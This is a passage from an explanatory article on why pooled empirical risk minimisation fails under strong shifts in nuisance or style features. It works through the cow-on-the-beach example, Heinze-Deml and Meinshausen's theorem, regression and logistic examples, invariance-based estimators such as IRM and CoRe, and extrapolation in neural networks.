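# Why pooled training fails when nuisance features shift strongly, and whether invariance-based estimators avoid it

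## What are pooled training, nuisance features and distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later applied to. Harmful shifts often involve nuisance features, which are properties of the input, such as the background of a photograph, that help predict the right answer in the training data but whose link to that answer can change. The usual method, pooled training, combines all the examples and picks the model with the lowest average error, so the chosen model tends to use the background wherever it helps. Over the past decade, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed methods for finding features whose link to the answer stays the same when conditions change.

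The standard illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a neural network on labelled photographs to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a clear picture of a cow on a beach.

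The beach example comes from a real case. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service, returned for photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow at the seaside included water and beach, and not cow. Image models have changed a great deal since 2018, but the problem persists. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that current models that handle both images and text may still rely on the background when the object is missing or hard to make out, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that the usual evaluations of such models do not check for this.

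### Loss, risk and the pooled estimator

Write $x$ for an input (the pixels of a photograph), $y$ for its label, and $f_\theta(x)$ for the prediction of a model with parameters $\theta$. A loss $\ell(y, f_\theta(x))$ is a number, zero or larger, that measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; in practice people train classifiers with smoother losses that also grow with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. The risk is the expected loss under a probability distribution $P$ of inputs and labels:

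$$R(\theta) = E_P\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big].$$

We can't minimise the risk directly because we don't know $P$. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes the standard alternative, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model that minimises the average loss on the $n$ training examples instead. Least squares and maximum likelihood are special cases.

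The justification for ERM assumes, as Vapnik does, that the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution and the labels from a fixed conditional distribution. The average loss of any single model then approaches its risk as the number of examples grows. But ERM searches through many models and could pick one whose training loss is low by luck, so it also requires uniform convergence, meaning that the largest gap between average loss and risk, over all the models in the search, shrinks to zero. Vapnik gives this as a necessary and sufficient condition for ERM to approach the lowest risk that any model in the set can achieve. The speed of convergence depends on the number of examples relative to the capacity of the set of models, which is roughly the number of points that the models can label in every possible way. When there are many examples relative to the capacity, a low training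 loss is good evidence of a low risk.

But this is the risk under the distribution that produced the training data, and the argument gives no guarantee for any other distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a student recalls a professor calling the assumption of identical distributions "the big lie in machine learning".

The pooled estimator is the ERM solution on all the training examples together, whatever their source. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, define it as

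$$\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{pool}} = \arg\min_\theta \big[\hat R(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathrm{pen}(\theta)\big],$$

where $\hat R(\theta)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples and the second term is an ordinary penalty on complexity, for example the sum of the squared weights of a network. Nothing in the formula records where an example came from or which object it shows. Common practice often goes a step further and shuffles the data before dividing them into training and test sets. The NIST collection of handwritten digits, for instance, came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST benchmark mixed the writers so that both halves would look alike. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass. It also, as Arjovsky and colleagues object, throws away the evidence about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

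*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, classifies the ways test data can differ from training data by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. The cow on the beach fits best under what the text calls semantic shift, where the task stays the same but the mechanism behind the nuisance features changes. No algorithm can handle arbitrary shift, so every method has to assume that something stays the same.

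### Core features and style features

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen state their assumption as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Written out as equations, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
Y &\leftarrow k_y(D, \varepsilon_Y)\\
\mathrm{ID} &\leftarrow k_{\mathrm{id}}(Y, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{ID}})\\
X^{\mathrm{core}} &\leftarrow k_{\mathrm{core}}(Y, \mathrm{ID})\\
X^{\mathrm{style}} &\leftarrow k_{\mathrm{style}}(Y, \mathrm{ID}, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{style}}) + \Delta\\
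X &\leftarrow k_x(X^{\mathrm{core}}, X^{\mathrm{style}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The $k$'s are functions and the $\varepsilon$'s are independent random noise. $D$ is the domain, meaning the unrecorded circumstances in which the picture was taken, and it influences which labels $Y$ occur. ID identifies an individual, such as a particular cow. The label and individual together determine the core features, such as body shape. They also influence the style features, because cows mostly stand on grass, but style also depends on random variation between pictures and on an outside intervention $\Delta$. The image $X$ mixes core and style features, and the model receives only the image.

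$\Delta$ appears only in the fourth line, so if it differs between domains, the distribution of the style features given the label and the individual can change, while that of the core features cannot. A core feature is therefore a latent feature whose distribution given the label stays the same across domains, and a style feature (or nuisance feature) is one whose distribution given the label can change. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen list point of view, image quality, rotation, colour and posture as possible style features. Terms vary between papers. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) pairs core features with "spurious" ones, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) refers to content and environmental features. In all these works, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds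 in training but need not hold elsewhere.

In this graph the label causes the image. The photograph looks as it does because the animal is a cow. But if a person looks at an existing photograph and types "cow", the image causes the label, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concede in a footnote. In Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue, one student thinks that most image classification is of this kind, since the model imitates human annotators. The other replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the same patient rather than from the image. The direction matters because $P(Y \mid X)$ is often stable when the input causes the label and often unstable when the label causes the input.

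The graph does not determine which features are core and which are style. Whoever sets up the problem decides which properties $\Delta$ may change, based on what the classifier is for. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask, for example, whether grey is an integral part of being an elephant. A classifier for a camera in a game reserve can treat grey as core, because the elephants there are grey and will stay grey. The paper also mentions *Elmer*, the children's book about a patchwork elephant, whose readers need only one coloured elephant to accept that an elephant can have any colour. Grey is therefore a style feature for a classifier that has to deal with picture books.

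Even the background, the standard example of a nuisance feature, is sometimes useful for recognition. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) includes a photograph in which the owners standing behind a dog are critical for working out which dog it is. Another photograph shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow misleadingly suggests a snow leopard. A system that suppresses backgrounds does better on the cheetah and very probably fails on the dog.

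### Environments, interventions and groups

An environment is a set of conditions under which people collected data, with its own distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$. It may be a place, a period, a measuring instrument or an experimental condition. Beery and colleagues, for example, used images from camera traps, which are automatic cameras that biologists fix at one spot, so each camera's background hardly varies from image to image. From twenty locations in the American Southwest, they picked nine at random for testing only. Each location is an environment, and the task is to recognise the same species against backgrounds absent from the training data.

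Arjovsky and colleagues use the cow example again to show what two environments can reveal. In one country, 80% of the cow pictures have a green background, and in another, 90% do. To complete the arithmetic, suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that 20% of the camel pictures have a green background in the first country and 10% in the second. A picture with a green background then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. If we pool equal numbers of pictures from both, the probability is 0.85, so green looks like a dependable clue. In a third country, where only 10% of the cow pictures and 90% of the camel pictures have a green background, the probability is 0.1.

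An intervention is an outside change to the process that generates a variable. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen need only one kind, the shift $\Delta$ added to the style features. Arjovsky and colleagues allow more kinds. They start from a structural equation model, a list of equations like the five above, and define an intervention as the replacement of one or more of them. A valid intervention must leave the graph free of loops, must not change the average of the label given its direct causes, and must keep the label's variance around that average within a finite range. Every valid intervention produces an environment. The set of all environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, includes those that somebody could visit and hypothetical ones, such as their example of a world in which we switch off the Sun. The training data cover only a few of these environments.

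A group is smaller than an environment and consists of training examples that share both a label and an identifier. If the task is to detect glasses, all photographs of one person wearing glasses form one group, and photographs of the same person without glasses form another. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen count grouped examples as $c = n - m$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $m$ the number of distinct pairs of label and identifier. For example, if three of ten photographs show the same cow and the other seven show different animals, then $m = 8$ and $c = 2$. An example without an identifier counts as a group of one. People can also create groups by pairing a picture with a rotated or recoloured copy.

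### Worst-case loss, and over which distributions

Once the test distribution can differ from the training distribution, the risk under $P$ is the wrong target. A common replacement is the worst-case loss, the largest expected loss over a stated set $\mathcal{F}$ of distributions:

$$\sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}} E_F\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big].$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the training distribution, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk. Arjovsky and colleagues take $\mathcal{F}$ to be all environments and write the worst-case risk as $R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f)$, where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$.

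The worst-case problem depends on the choice of set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field of the same name, where this set is called the ambiguity set. It is often a ball containing all distributions within some distance $\epsilon$ of a reference distribution, usually that of the training data. The distance may be a $\phi$-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. As the radius $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the worst-case problem becomes the ordinary one.

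A small ball allows slight changes in every direction, which suits adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to fool a model. It is poorly suited to the cow on the beach, because replacing a meadow with sand and sea changes most of the pixels. A ball wide enough to include the beach would also include distributions in which the cows themselves are unrecognizable, and no model could do well on those.

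Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead measure distance along the style features alone. Their set is

$$\mathcal{F}_\xi = \{F : D_{\mathrm{style}}(F_0, F) \le \xi\},$$

where $F_0$ is the training distribution and $D_{\mathrm{style}}$ is a Wasserstein-type distance between the style features before and after the shift, with label and individual held constant. They scale it by the natural variation in the training data. If the greenness of the background varies with a standard deviation of 2 across pictures of the same cow, a shift of 6 counts as $(6/2)^2 = 9$. Such a set can grow very large without ever touching the shape of the cow. Letting $\xi$ go to infinity gives the loss $L_\infty(\theta)$ under arbitrarily strong style interventions, the quantity that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove to be infinite for the pooled estimator in a partly linear model.

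### Two kinds of extra information

Nobody can compute $D_{\mathrm{style}}$ in advance, because nobody knows which features will shift, and the photographs alone are not enough to find out. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes the general point that both kinds of feature predict the label and are equally useful for modelling the input, so the input alone is not enough to tell them apart. The training data must contain additional information to distinguish them.

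One option is to label each example with its environment, such as the country, camera or laboratory it came from. Comparing environments then shows that the link between cows and green moves from 0.8 to 0.9. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses these labels to search for an invariant predictor. Such a predictor combines a representation, meaning the features a model computes before its final step, with a final classifier that is optimal in every environment.

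Group identifiers work without any record of the domain. For example, an identifier might link two photographs of the same cow, one in a meadow and one in a barn. In the graph above, label and individual together determine the core features, so any difference between a model's predictions for the two pictures must come from style. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's conditional variance regularisation (CoRe) penalises such differences and needs identifiers for only a small fraction of the images.

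Either kind of information helps only if style varies within it. Splitting one dataset randomly into two environments doesn't help, because style is distributed about the same way in both. Nor can a method learn that the meadow is irrelevant from ten pictures of a cow in the same meadow.

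## Why can the loss of a pooled estimator grow without limit?

Pooled training uses neither environment labels nor group identifiers. A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much error this can cause. It has only three variables, so we can work out every number by hand.

### A regression with one cause and one effect

The equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
X_1 &\leftarrow N(0, s)\\
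Y &\leftarrow X_1 + N(0, s)\\
X_2 &\leftarrow Y + N(0, 1),
\end{aligned}
$$

where each $N(0, s)$ is fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $s$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. Say that $Y$ is the severity of an illness, $X_1$ is exposure to whatever causes it, and $X_2$ is the reading of an instrument that measures the severity with a small error.

The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The set of all environments is much larger, because it allows any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, for example an instrument that always shows a million, and lets the noise variance of $Y$ vary within a finite range. $X_2$ is a nuisance feature only because of these other environments. Its relation to $Y$ is exactly the same in both training environments, so the pooled data contain no evidence that it could change.

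Now fit $\hat Y = aX_1 + bX_2$ by least squares to a large sample, half from each environment. We need five averages. In an environment with variance $s$ they are $E[X_1^2] = s$, $E[X_1X_2] = s$, $E[X_2^2] = 2s+1$, $E[X_1Y] = s$ and $E[X_2Y] = 2s$. All five are linear in $s$, so pooling 10 and 20 has the same effect as setting $s = 15$. The squared error is smallest where its derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are zero, which gives

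$$
15a + 15b = 15, \qquad 15a + 31b = 30.
$$

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $16b = 15$. The pooled weights are therefore $a = 1/16$ and $b = 15/16$.

These weights suit the training data. $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 15, while the instrument, $X_2$, is more accurate, with noise of variance 1. Least squares weights the two in inverse proportion to those variances. If $U$ is the noise in $Y$ and $V$ the noise in $X_2$, the pooled rule has error $U/16 - 15V/16$ and mean squared error $(15 + 225)/256 \approx 0.94$. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has error $U$ and a training risk of 15, which is sixteen times as large.

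Then somebody recalibrates the instrument and adds $d$ to every reading. The error of the pooled rule changes by $15d/16$, and its risk becomes

$$
R(d) \approx 0.94 + 0.88\,d^2.
$$

The rule that uses $X_1$ alone still has a risk of 15. The pooled rule's risk reaches 15 at $|d| = 4$ and keeps growing without bound as $|d|$ increases. It is about 89 at $d = 10$ and about $8.8 \times 10^{11}$ if the instrument is stuck at a million.

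A shift of 4 is large compared with the instrument's own noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. But the readings in the pooled data have a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the shift would not look strange to someone who sees only the readings.

The pooled rule can also do worse than the $X_1$ rule when the instrument doesn't change. In an environment with $s = 0.1$, exposure predicts the illness almost perfectly, and the $X_1$ rule has a risk of 0.1, while the pooled rule has a risk of 0.88, nearly nine times as much. The pooled risk stays near 0.88 as $s$ goes to zero, so this kind of change can't make the loss much larger. Of the two changes, only the shift in $X_2$ makes the loss grow without limit.

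Fitting a separate regression in each environment would have revealed the problem, because the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ change from 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment to 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Reweighting the environments doesn't help, since it only moves the weight on $X_2$ between 10/11 and 20/21. Minimising the largest training error instead of the average doesn't help either, because this amounts to reweighting under regularity conditions, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove.

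### Is the rule that uses only the cause safe?

Arjovsky and colleagues state that $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only predictor with finite worst-case risk in this example. This is easy to check for linear rules without a constant term. Any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the risk grow without limit as $X_2$ goes to infinity. If the weight on $X_1$ is $a \neq 1$, the error contains $(1-a)X_1$, which an intervention on $X_1$ can make arbitrarily large.

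The example is a special case of a known result. *Anchor regression* (2018) states that, in a linear causal model, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk over all interventions on variables other than $Y$. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the corresponding guarantee without assuming linearity. If $Y$ is a function of its direct causes plus independent mean-zero noise, and nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself, then predicting $Y$ with this function gives a squared-error risk equal to the noise variance under every allowed intervention.

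However, these guarantees apply to the true function. Kühne and colleagues point out that an intervention can move the inputs outside the range of the training data, where a learned predictor is only as good as the assumptions used to extrapolate. The problem arises even in the three-variable example. If we regress $Y$ on $X_1$ with 10,000 examples, the slope has a standard error of 0.01. Suppose the estimate is 1.01. The prediction error then contains $0.01X_1$, so the risk grows without limit as $X_1$ goes to infinity. The *estimated* causal rule therefore also has infinite worst-case risk over the full set of environments, although it does protect against every change in $X_2$.

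### The theorem for logistic regression

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a similar result for classifying images. They keep the causal graph described above but assume that style enters the image linearly:

$$
X \leftarrow k_x(X^{\mathrm{core}}) + W X^{\mathrm{style}}.
$$

$W$ is a matrix with one row for each of the $p$ pixels and one column for each of the $q$ style features. Each column lists how much every pixel changes when one style feature goes up by 1. For overall brightness, the column would contain the same number in every row. The core features can affect the pixels in any way, through the function $k_x$.

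The label $Y$ is 1 or $-1$ (for example, cow or camel). A logistic regression computes a score $x^t\theta$, which is a weighted sum of the pixels, and predicts 1 if the score is positive. The loss, $\log(1 + \exp(-y\,x^t\theta))$, is close to zero when the score has the right sign and is large in size. When the sign is wrong, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score.

The first half of their Theorem 1 is that, with probability 1,

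$$
L_\infty(\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{pool}}) = \infty,
$$

where $L_\infty$ is the worst-case loss under arbitrarily strong style interventions. It rests on two assumptions. One is that, for a given label and individual, the style features have a positive probability density around zero, so that style varies continuously in every direction. The other is that $W$ has full rank $q$, which means that no combination of style changes leaves the image as it was. A third assumption, about the number of grouped examples, matters only for the second half of the theorem, on the estimator that uses groups. The proof sets the complexity penalty to zero.

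The proof first shows that any weight on style makes the worst-case loss infinite. The $q$ entries of $W^t\theta$ measure how strongly the score responds to each style feature. If any entry is nonzero, some direction of style change $v$ makes $\gamma = \theta^t W v$ nonzero. Shifting the style of every picture by $\xi v$ then changes every score from $x^t\theta$ to $x^t\theta + \xi\gamma$.

For example, let $\gamma = 0.5$ and take a cow with a score of 3, which has a loss of 0.05. A shift of $\xi = -20$ lowers the score to $-7$ and raises the loss to 7. A shift of $-100$ raises the loss to 47. The same shifts lower the camels' loss, but it can't fall below zero, so the average loss goes to infinity as $\xi$ becomes more negative.

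It remains to show that pooled training does put some weight on style. Suppose it doesn't, so that $W^t\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{pool}} = 0$. At the minimum of the training loss, the slope is zero in every direction, including the directions $Wu$ that would add weight to style. Apart from its sign, the slope in such a direction is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\, x_i^t W u, \qquad r_i = \frac{y_i}{1 + \exp(y_i x_i^t \hat\theta)}.
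$$

The number $r_i$ is close to zero for a picture that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, but it is never exactly zero. Write each image as $x_i = x_i^0 + W x_i^{\mathrm{style}}$, where $x_i^0$ is the same picture without any style. The slope is then $(a + B)^t u$, with

$$
a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i W^t x_i^0, \qquad B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i W^t W x_i^{\mathrm{style}}.
$$

We assumed that $\hat\theta$ ignores style, so it is also the solution for the style-free pictures, and the $r_i$ don't depend on the style features. If we hold the labels and the style-free pictures fixed, then $a$ and the $r_i$ are fixed too, while $B$ is a weighted sum of continuous random draws. The slope is zero in all style directions only if $B = -a$, and a continuous random vector has probability zero of equaling a given point. So with probability 1, the assumption is false and the pooled estimator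 puts some weight on style.

### An infinite loss can come from a tiny weight

This proof does not require style to be correlated with the label. The theorem would still hold if cows and camels appeared equally often on grass, because sampling noise would make the fitted weight on grass differ from zero.

That weight would be small. If a style feature has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of everything else, its weight in a logistic regression has a standard error of roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$ or more, which is 0.02 for 10,000 examples. If a model has a weight of 0.02 on grass, changing its score by 4 takes a shift of 200 standard deviations. If another model learned a weight of 2 because most of its cows stood on grass, the same change takes a shift of 2. Beach images would therefore make the second model's predictions much worse but not the first's, even though $L_\infty$ is infinite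 for both.

In the regression example, the loss of a rule with weights of 0.99 on $X_1$ and 0.01 on $X_2$ also grows without limit, but the rule becomes worse than the $X_1$ rule only when $|d|$ exceeds about 55.

$L_\infty$ is infinite at every sample size, even when style is pure noise and the weight on it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. So the theorem is no evidence that a particular trained model relies heavily on its nuisance features. To judge that, we need to know the size of the weight and the size of the shift. The log loss never rises by more than the score changes, so a style shift $\Delta$ adds at most $|\theta^t W \Delta|$ to the loss on any picture. Unlike $L_\infty$, this bound distinguishes the two models.

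The measure $L_\infty$ also ranks a useless classifier above every pooled estimator, including one that is right 99% of the time and has a weight of 0.02 on grass. With $\theta = 0$, the model ignores the picture and gives both labels a probability of one half, so its loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ under any shift. (Ignoring the inputs isn't safe in the regression example, because shifting $X_1$ also moves $Y$.) In the second half of the theorem, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen set a more demanding goal for their own estimator, which is to reach the lowest $L_\infty$ that any $\theta$ can achieve. How far this minimum is below $\log 2$ depends on how well the core features predict the label when the model uses no direction that style can affect.

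The theorem requires continuous style, so there can be an exception when style takes only a few values. Suppose someone photographs every animal twice, once in a meadow and once on sand. The background occupies its own pixels, and we code it as $+1$ or $-1$. A model that ignores the background has the same $r_i$ for both pictures of an animal, so their style terms cancel and the slope is exactly zero. If the style-free problem has a solution, pooled training on this dataset can give the background zero weight. Such perfect balance takes deliberate effort, and an ordinary collection of photographs won't have it.

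### Error rates and bounded shifts

If we count mistakes instead of using the log loss, the worst case is finite for every model, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The size of the worst case then depends on whether the shift is the same for both classes.

Suppose a model that puts some weight on style classifies equal numbers of cow and camel pictures. A strong shift that is the same for every picture moves all the scores to one side, so the model labels every picture a camel, for example, and is wrong half the time. A strong shift that depends on the label can push the cows towards "camel" and the camels towards "cow", which makes the model wrong every time. If the shift moves the scores by a large amount $t$, the average log loss is about $t/2$ when the shift is common to all pictures and about $t$ when it pushes each class the wrong way. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's set of distributions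 includes both kinds of shift, because it limits only the average change in style over all labels and individuals, and the change may differ between labels.

They also give an artificial example in which the style of only one class shifts. The training data are 20,000 points in a plane, and style is the direction $(1, -0.75)$. The pooled classifier makes no errors on the training points. When they shift the style of class 1 at test time, the classifier gets every point of that class wrong, for a total error of about 51%. In their experiments with photographs of faces, the link between image quality and glasses reverses at test time, and the pooled network's error rises to 65%.

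Using an error rate doesn't by itself restore the distinction between small and large weights. If shifts can be arbitrarily strong, a weight of 0.02 leads to 100% error just as a weight of 2 does. The size of the weight matters again when the shift is limited. Pixel values, for example, have a minimum and a maximum, so a change in brightness can change the score by at most the style weight times the available range.

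The relevant weight, though, is the one on the style feature, not on a single pixel. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 0.001. Changing one pixel changes the score by at most 0.001, but changing the whole image from black to white changes it by 10.

The size of shift to expect depends on the application, and sometimes on the people in it. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that sets premiums with a model that uses a car's colour and its number of safety features. Colour is correlated with claims but doesn't cause them. Drivers can use online quotes to find out which colour is cheaper to insure and buy a car in that colour, which lowers the model's predictions but leaves the true probability of a claim unchanged. These drivers want a low premium rather than the largest possible prediction error, so the worst case is only an upper limit on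 the harm they do. The limited number of colours also limits the shift. When shifts have a known limit, the prediction rule with the smallest worst-case loss usually keeps some weight on the nuisance feature.

### Models that are not linear

The unlimited loss also depends on the straight line in the model. In the regression example, we can write the pooled rule as

$$
\hat Y = X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}(X_2 - X_1),
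$$

that is, start from the cause and correct the prediction by the instrument reading. Now cap the correction at 12 in either direction. In the training data the correction has a standard deviation of 3.75, so the cap rarely matters and the risk hardly changes. But if the instrument shows a million, the correction is 12 and no more, and with $s = 15$ the risk is $15 + 144 = 159$. That is a poor result compared with 15, but it is finite. The rule uses $X_2$ and still has a bounded loss, so Arjovsky and colleagues' claim that only the $X_1$ rule has finite worst-case risk fails once we allow nonlinear rules.

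The loss of a neural network may or may not grow without limit. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. A plain network of this type is piecewise linear, so if we keep moving the input in one direction, the output eventually follows a straight line. If that line has a nonzero slope, the output grows without limit, as in the theorem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) claims divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network.

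Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Probabilities can't diverge, as the same paper notes, but the log loss still can, because the probability of the correct label can get arbitrarily close to zero. Bounding the loss requires bounded scores, which a normalisation layer just before the final linear layer provides.

There is also evidence that deep networks' predictions often become less extreme far from their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets of images and text. It measured how unusual each test set was by how well a small model could learn to tell it apart from the training data. The more unusual the test set was, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant prediction that minimises the training loss.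 For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each label. With two equally common labels, its loss is $\log 2$, the same as the coin toss.

Their explanation is that the weights in the later layers respond mainly to the few directions that mattered in training. Signals from unusual inputs lie mostly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the output ends up depending on the network's built-in constants. Kang and colleagues support this with measurements on small image networks and a theorem for a simplified type of network. They found exceptions to this tendency, including adversarial inputs. Their networks are old, but in 2026 *Exactness at Inference* still treated their finding as a counterexample to the idea that networks diverge.

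This probably helps little with nuisance features. The paper's tests use changes such as noise, rotation, or sketches in place of photographs, which tend to remove the signals the network uses. But if the network learned to use meadows, a meadow behind a camel presumably produces a strong signal in exactly the directions the later layers respond to. The loss may therefore be high for an ordinary-looking change of background and fall back towards $\log 2$ only when the picture becomes unrecognisable.

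A bounded loss can also be harder to notice. *Exactness at Inference* describes a return to a constant prediction as more dangerous in some respects than divergence, because a plausible, middling prediction raises less suspicion than an absurd one.

### Does the pooled estimator exist when the classes are separable?

The proof for logistic regression assumes that the training loss has a minimum, which is not always true. If $\theta$ classifies every training example correctly, then $2\theta$ does too, with scores twice as large and a lower loss, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. Without a penalty, $\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{pool}}$ is then undefined. This is common. It happens in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's example with points in a plane, and it generally happens when each image has more pixels than there are training images.

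A ridge penalty, $\gamma$ times the sum of the squared weights, guarantees that a minimum exists. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen include one in all their comparisons. They say the proof extends to ridge penalties that shrink fast enough as the sample grows, but the claim about the pooled estimator holds for a ridge penalty of any fixed size. The penalty adds $2\gamma\,\theta^t W u$ to the slope in a style direction, and this is zero whenever $W^t\theta = 0$. The condition $B = -a$ and its probability are therefore unchanged.

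As Kang and colleagues recount for a class of deep networks, gradient descent with very small steps converges only in direction when the data are separable and there is no penalty. The weights grow forever, while their proportions tend towards a solution that separates the examples by a wide margin relative to the size of the weights.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs. The first equals the label, so it is a perfect core feature, and the second is style noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the label. If the noise agrees in sign with the label in some examples and disagrees in others, the classifier with the widest margin uses only the core feature, so the direction of the weights converges to one with no style in it. However, the style weight itself settles at a small value that is almost never zero, typically around 0.01 for 10,000 examples, while the core weight keeps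 growing. Flipping a prediction takes a style shift of about 100 standard deviations early in training and about 1,000 by the time the core weight has reached 10, but $L_\infty$ is infinite throughout because the style weight is not zero.

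## Why do neural networks rely on nuisance features even when the core features suffice?

When a style feature is pure noise, pooled training gives it only a small weight. But backgrounds and colours usually predict the label in the training data, and trained networks often use them even though the animal's shape would be enough. This can happen because the core feature is noisy, so style adds information, or because a small sample contains a chance correlation. It also happens when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. More data from the same source helps in only some of these cases.

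### When the core feature is noisy

In the regression example, the pooled rule relied on the instrument because its reading was a more accurate predictor than the cause. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a similar problem for classification. The label is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A core input $Z$ equals the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$, and a style input $S$ equals it with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, with independent errors. The number $\gamma$ is the same in every environment, while $\rho$ can change.

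In Li's simulations, $\gamma = 0.55$ and the training value of $\rho$ is 0.8, so the core input $Z$ is right 77.5% of the time and the style input $S$ is right 90% of the time. Li proves that logistic regression with a ridge penalty of any size gives $S$ a larger weight than $Z$ whenever the training $\rho$ is above $\gamma$. The prediction then always equals $S$, even when the two inputs disagree.

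Whether this switch causes failure depends on the new environment. With $\rho = 0.7$, the learned rule has an error of 15%, compared with 22.5% for the core rule, which follows $Z$. With $\rho = -0.3$, the learned rule's error is 65%. In general, its error exceeds that of the core rule by $(\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}})/2$, so we can't tell from the training data alone whether using the shortcut will do harm. The switch is abrupt because the inputs have only two values. In the regression example, the weight moves gradually from one feature to the other.

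More data from the same source makes the reliance on style more certain. If a learner only chooses between following $Z$ and following $S$, it chooses $S$ with probability at least $1 - \exp(-n(\rho-\gamma)^2/8)$ by Li's bound, which is over 99% for 600 examples. A better measurement of the core feature helps, as does data from a different environment. Adding an equally large dataset with $\rho = -0.3$ lowers the average $\rho$ to 0.25, and even pooled training then follows $Z$.

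### When the correlation is an accident

Now suppose that style is unrelated to the label, but we have only 20 pictures. If each picture's background is grass or sand at random, the background will match the label in at least 14 pictures, or contradict it in at least 14, about 12% of the time. Among 100 such style features, we should expect about 12 to look like useful clues.

Here more data from the same source does help. With 2,000 pictures, the share whose background matches the label has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so the fitted weight on style shrinks.

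### An easy problem that should not cause trouble

Neither explanation covers a large dataset in which the animal's shape is always enough to identify the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this case by making the task as easy as possible. The core features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every environment. Core and style are independent given the label. Style takes only two values in training, and the input lists core and style separately, so the model doesn't have to disentangle them.

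In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label $y$, and the style feature equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. The data consist of four points, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. The maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training point, is the one with the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With weight $w$ on core and $v$ on style, this requires $w + Bv \ge 1$ and $w - Bv \ge 1$. Adding the two gives $w \ge 1$, so the smallest solution is $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. The classifier gives style no weight, however strongly style correlates with the label, as long as the data include both examples where the two agree and examples where they disagree.

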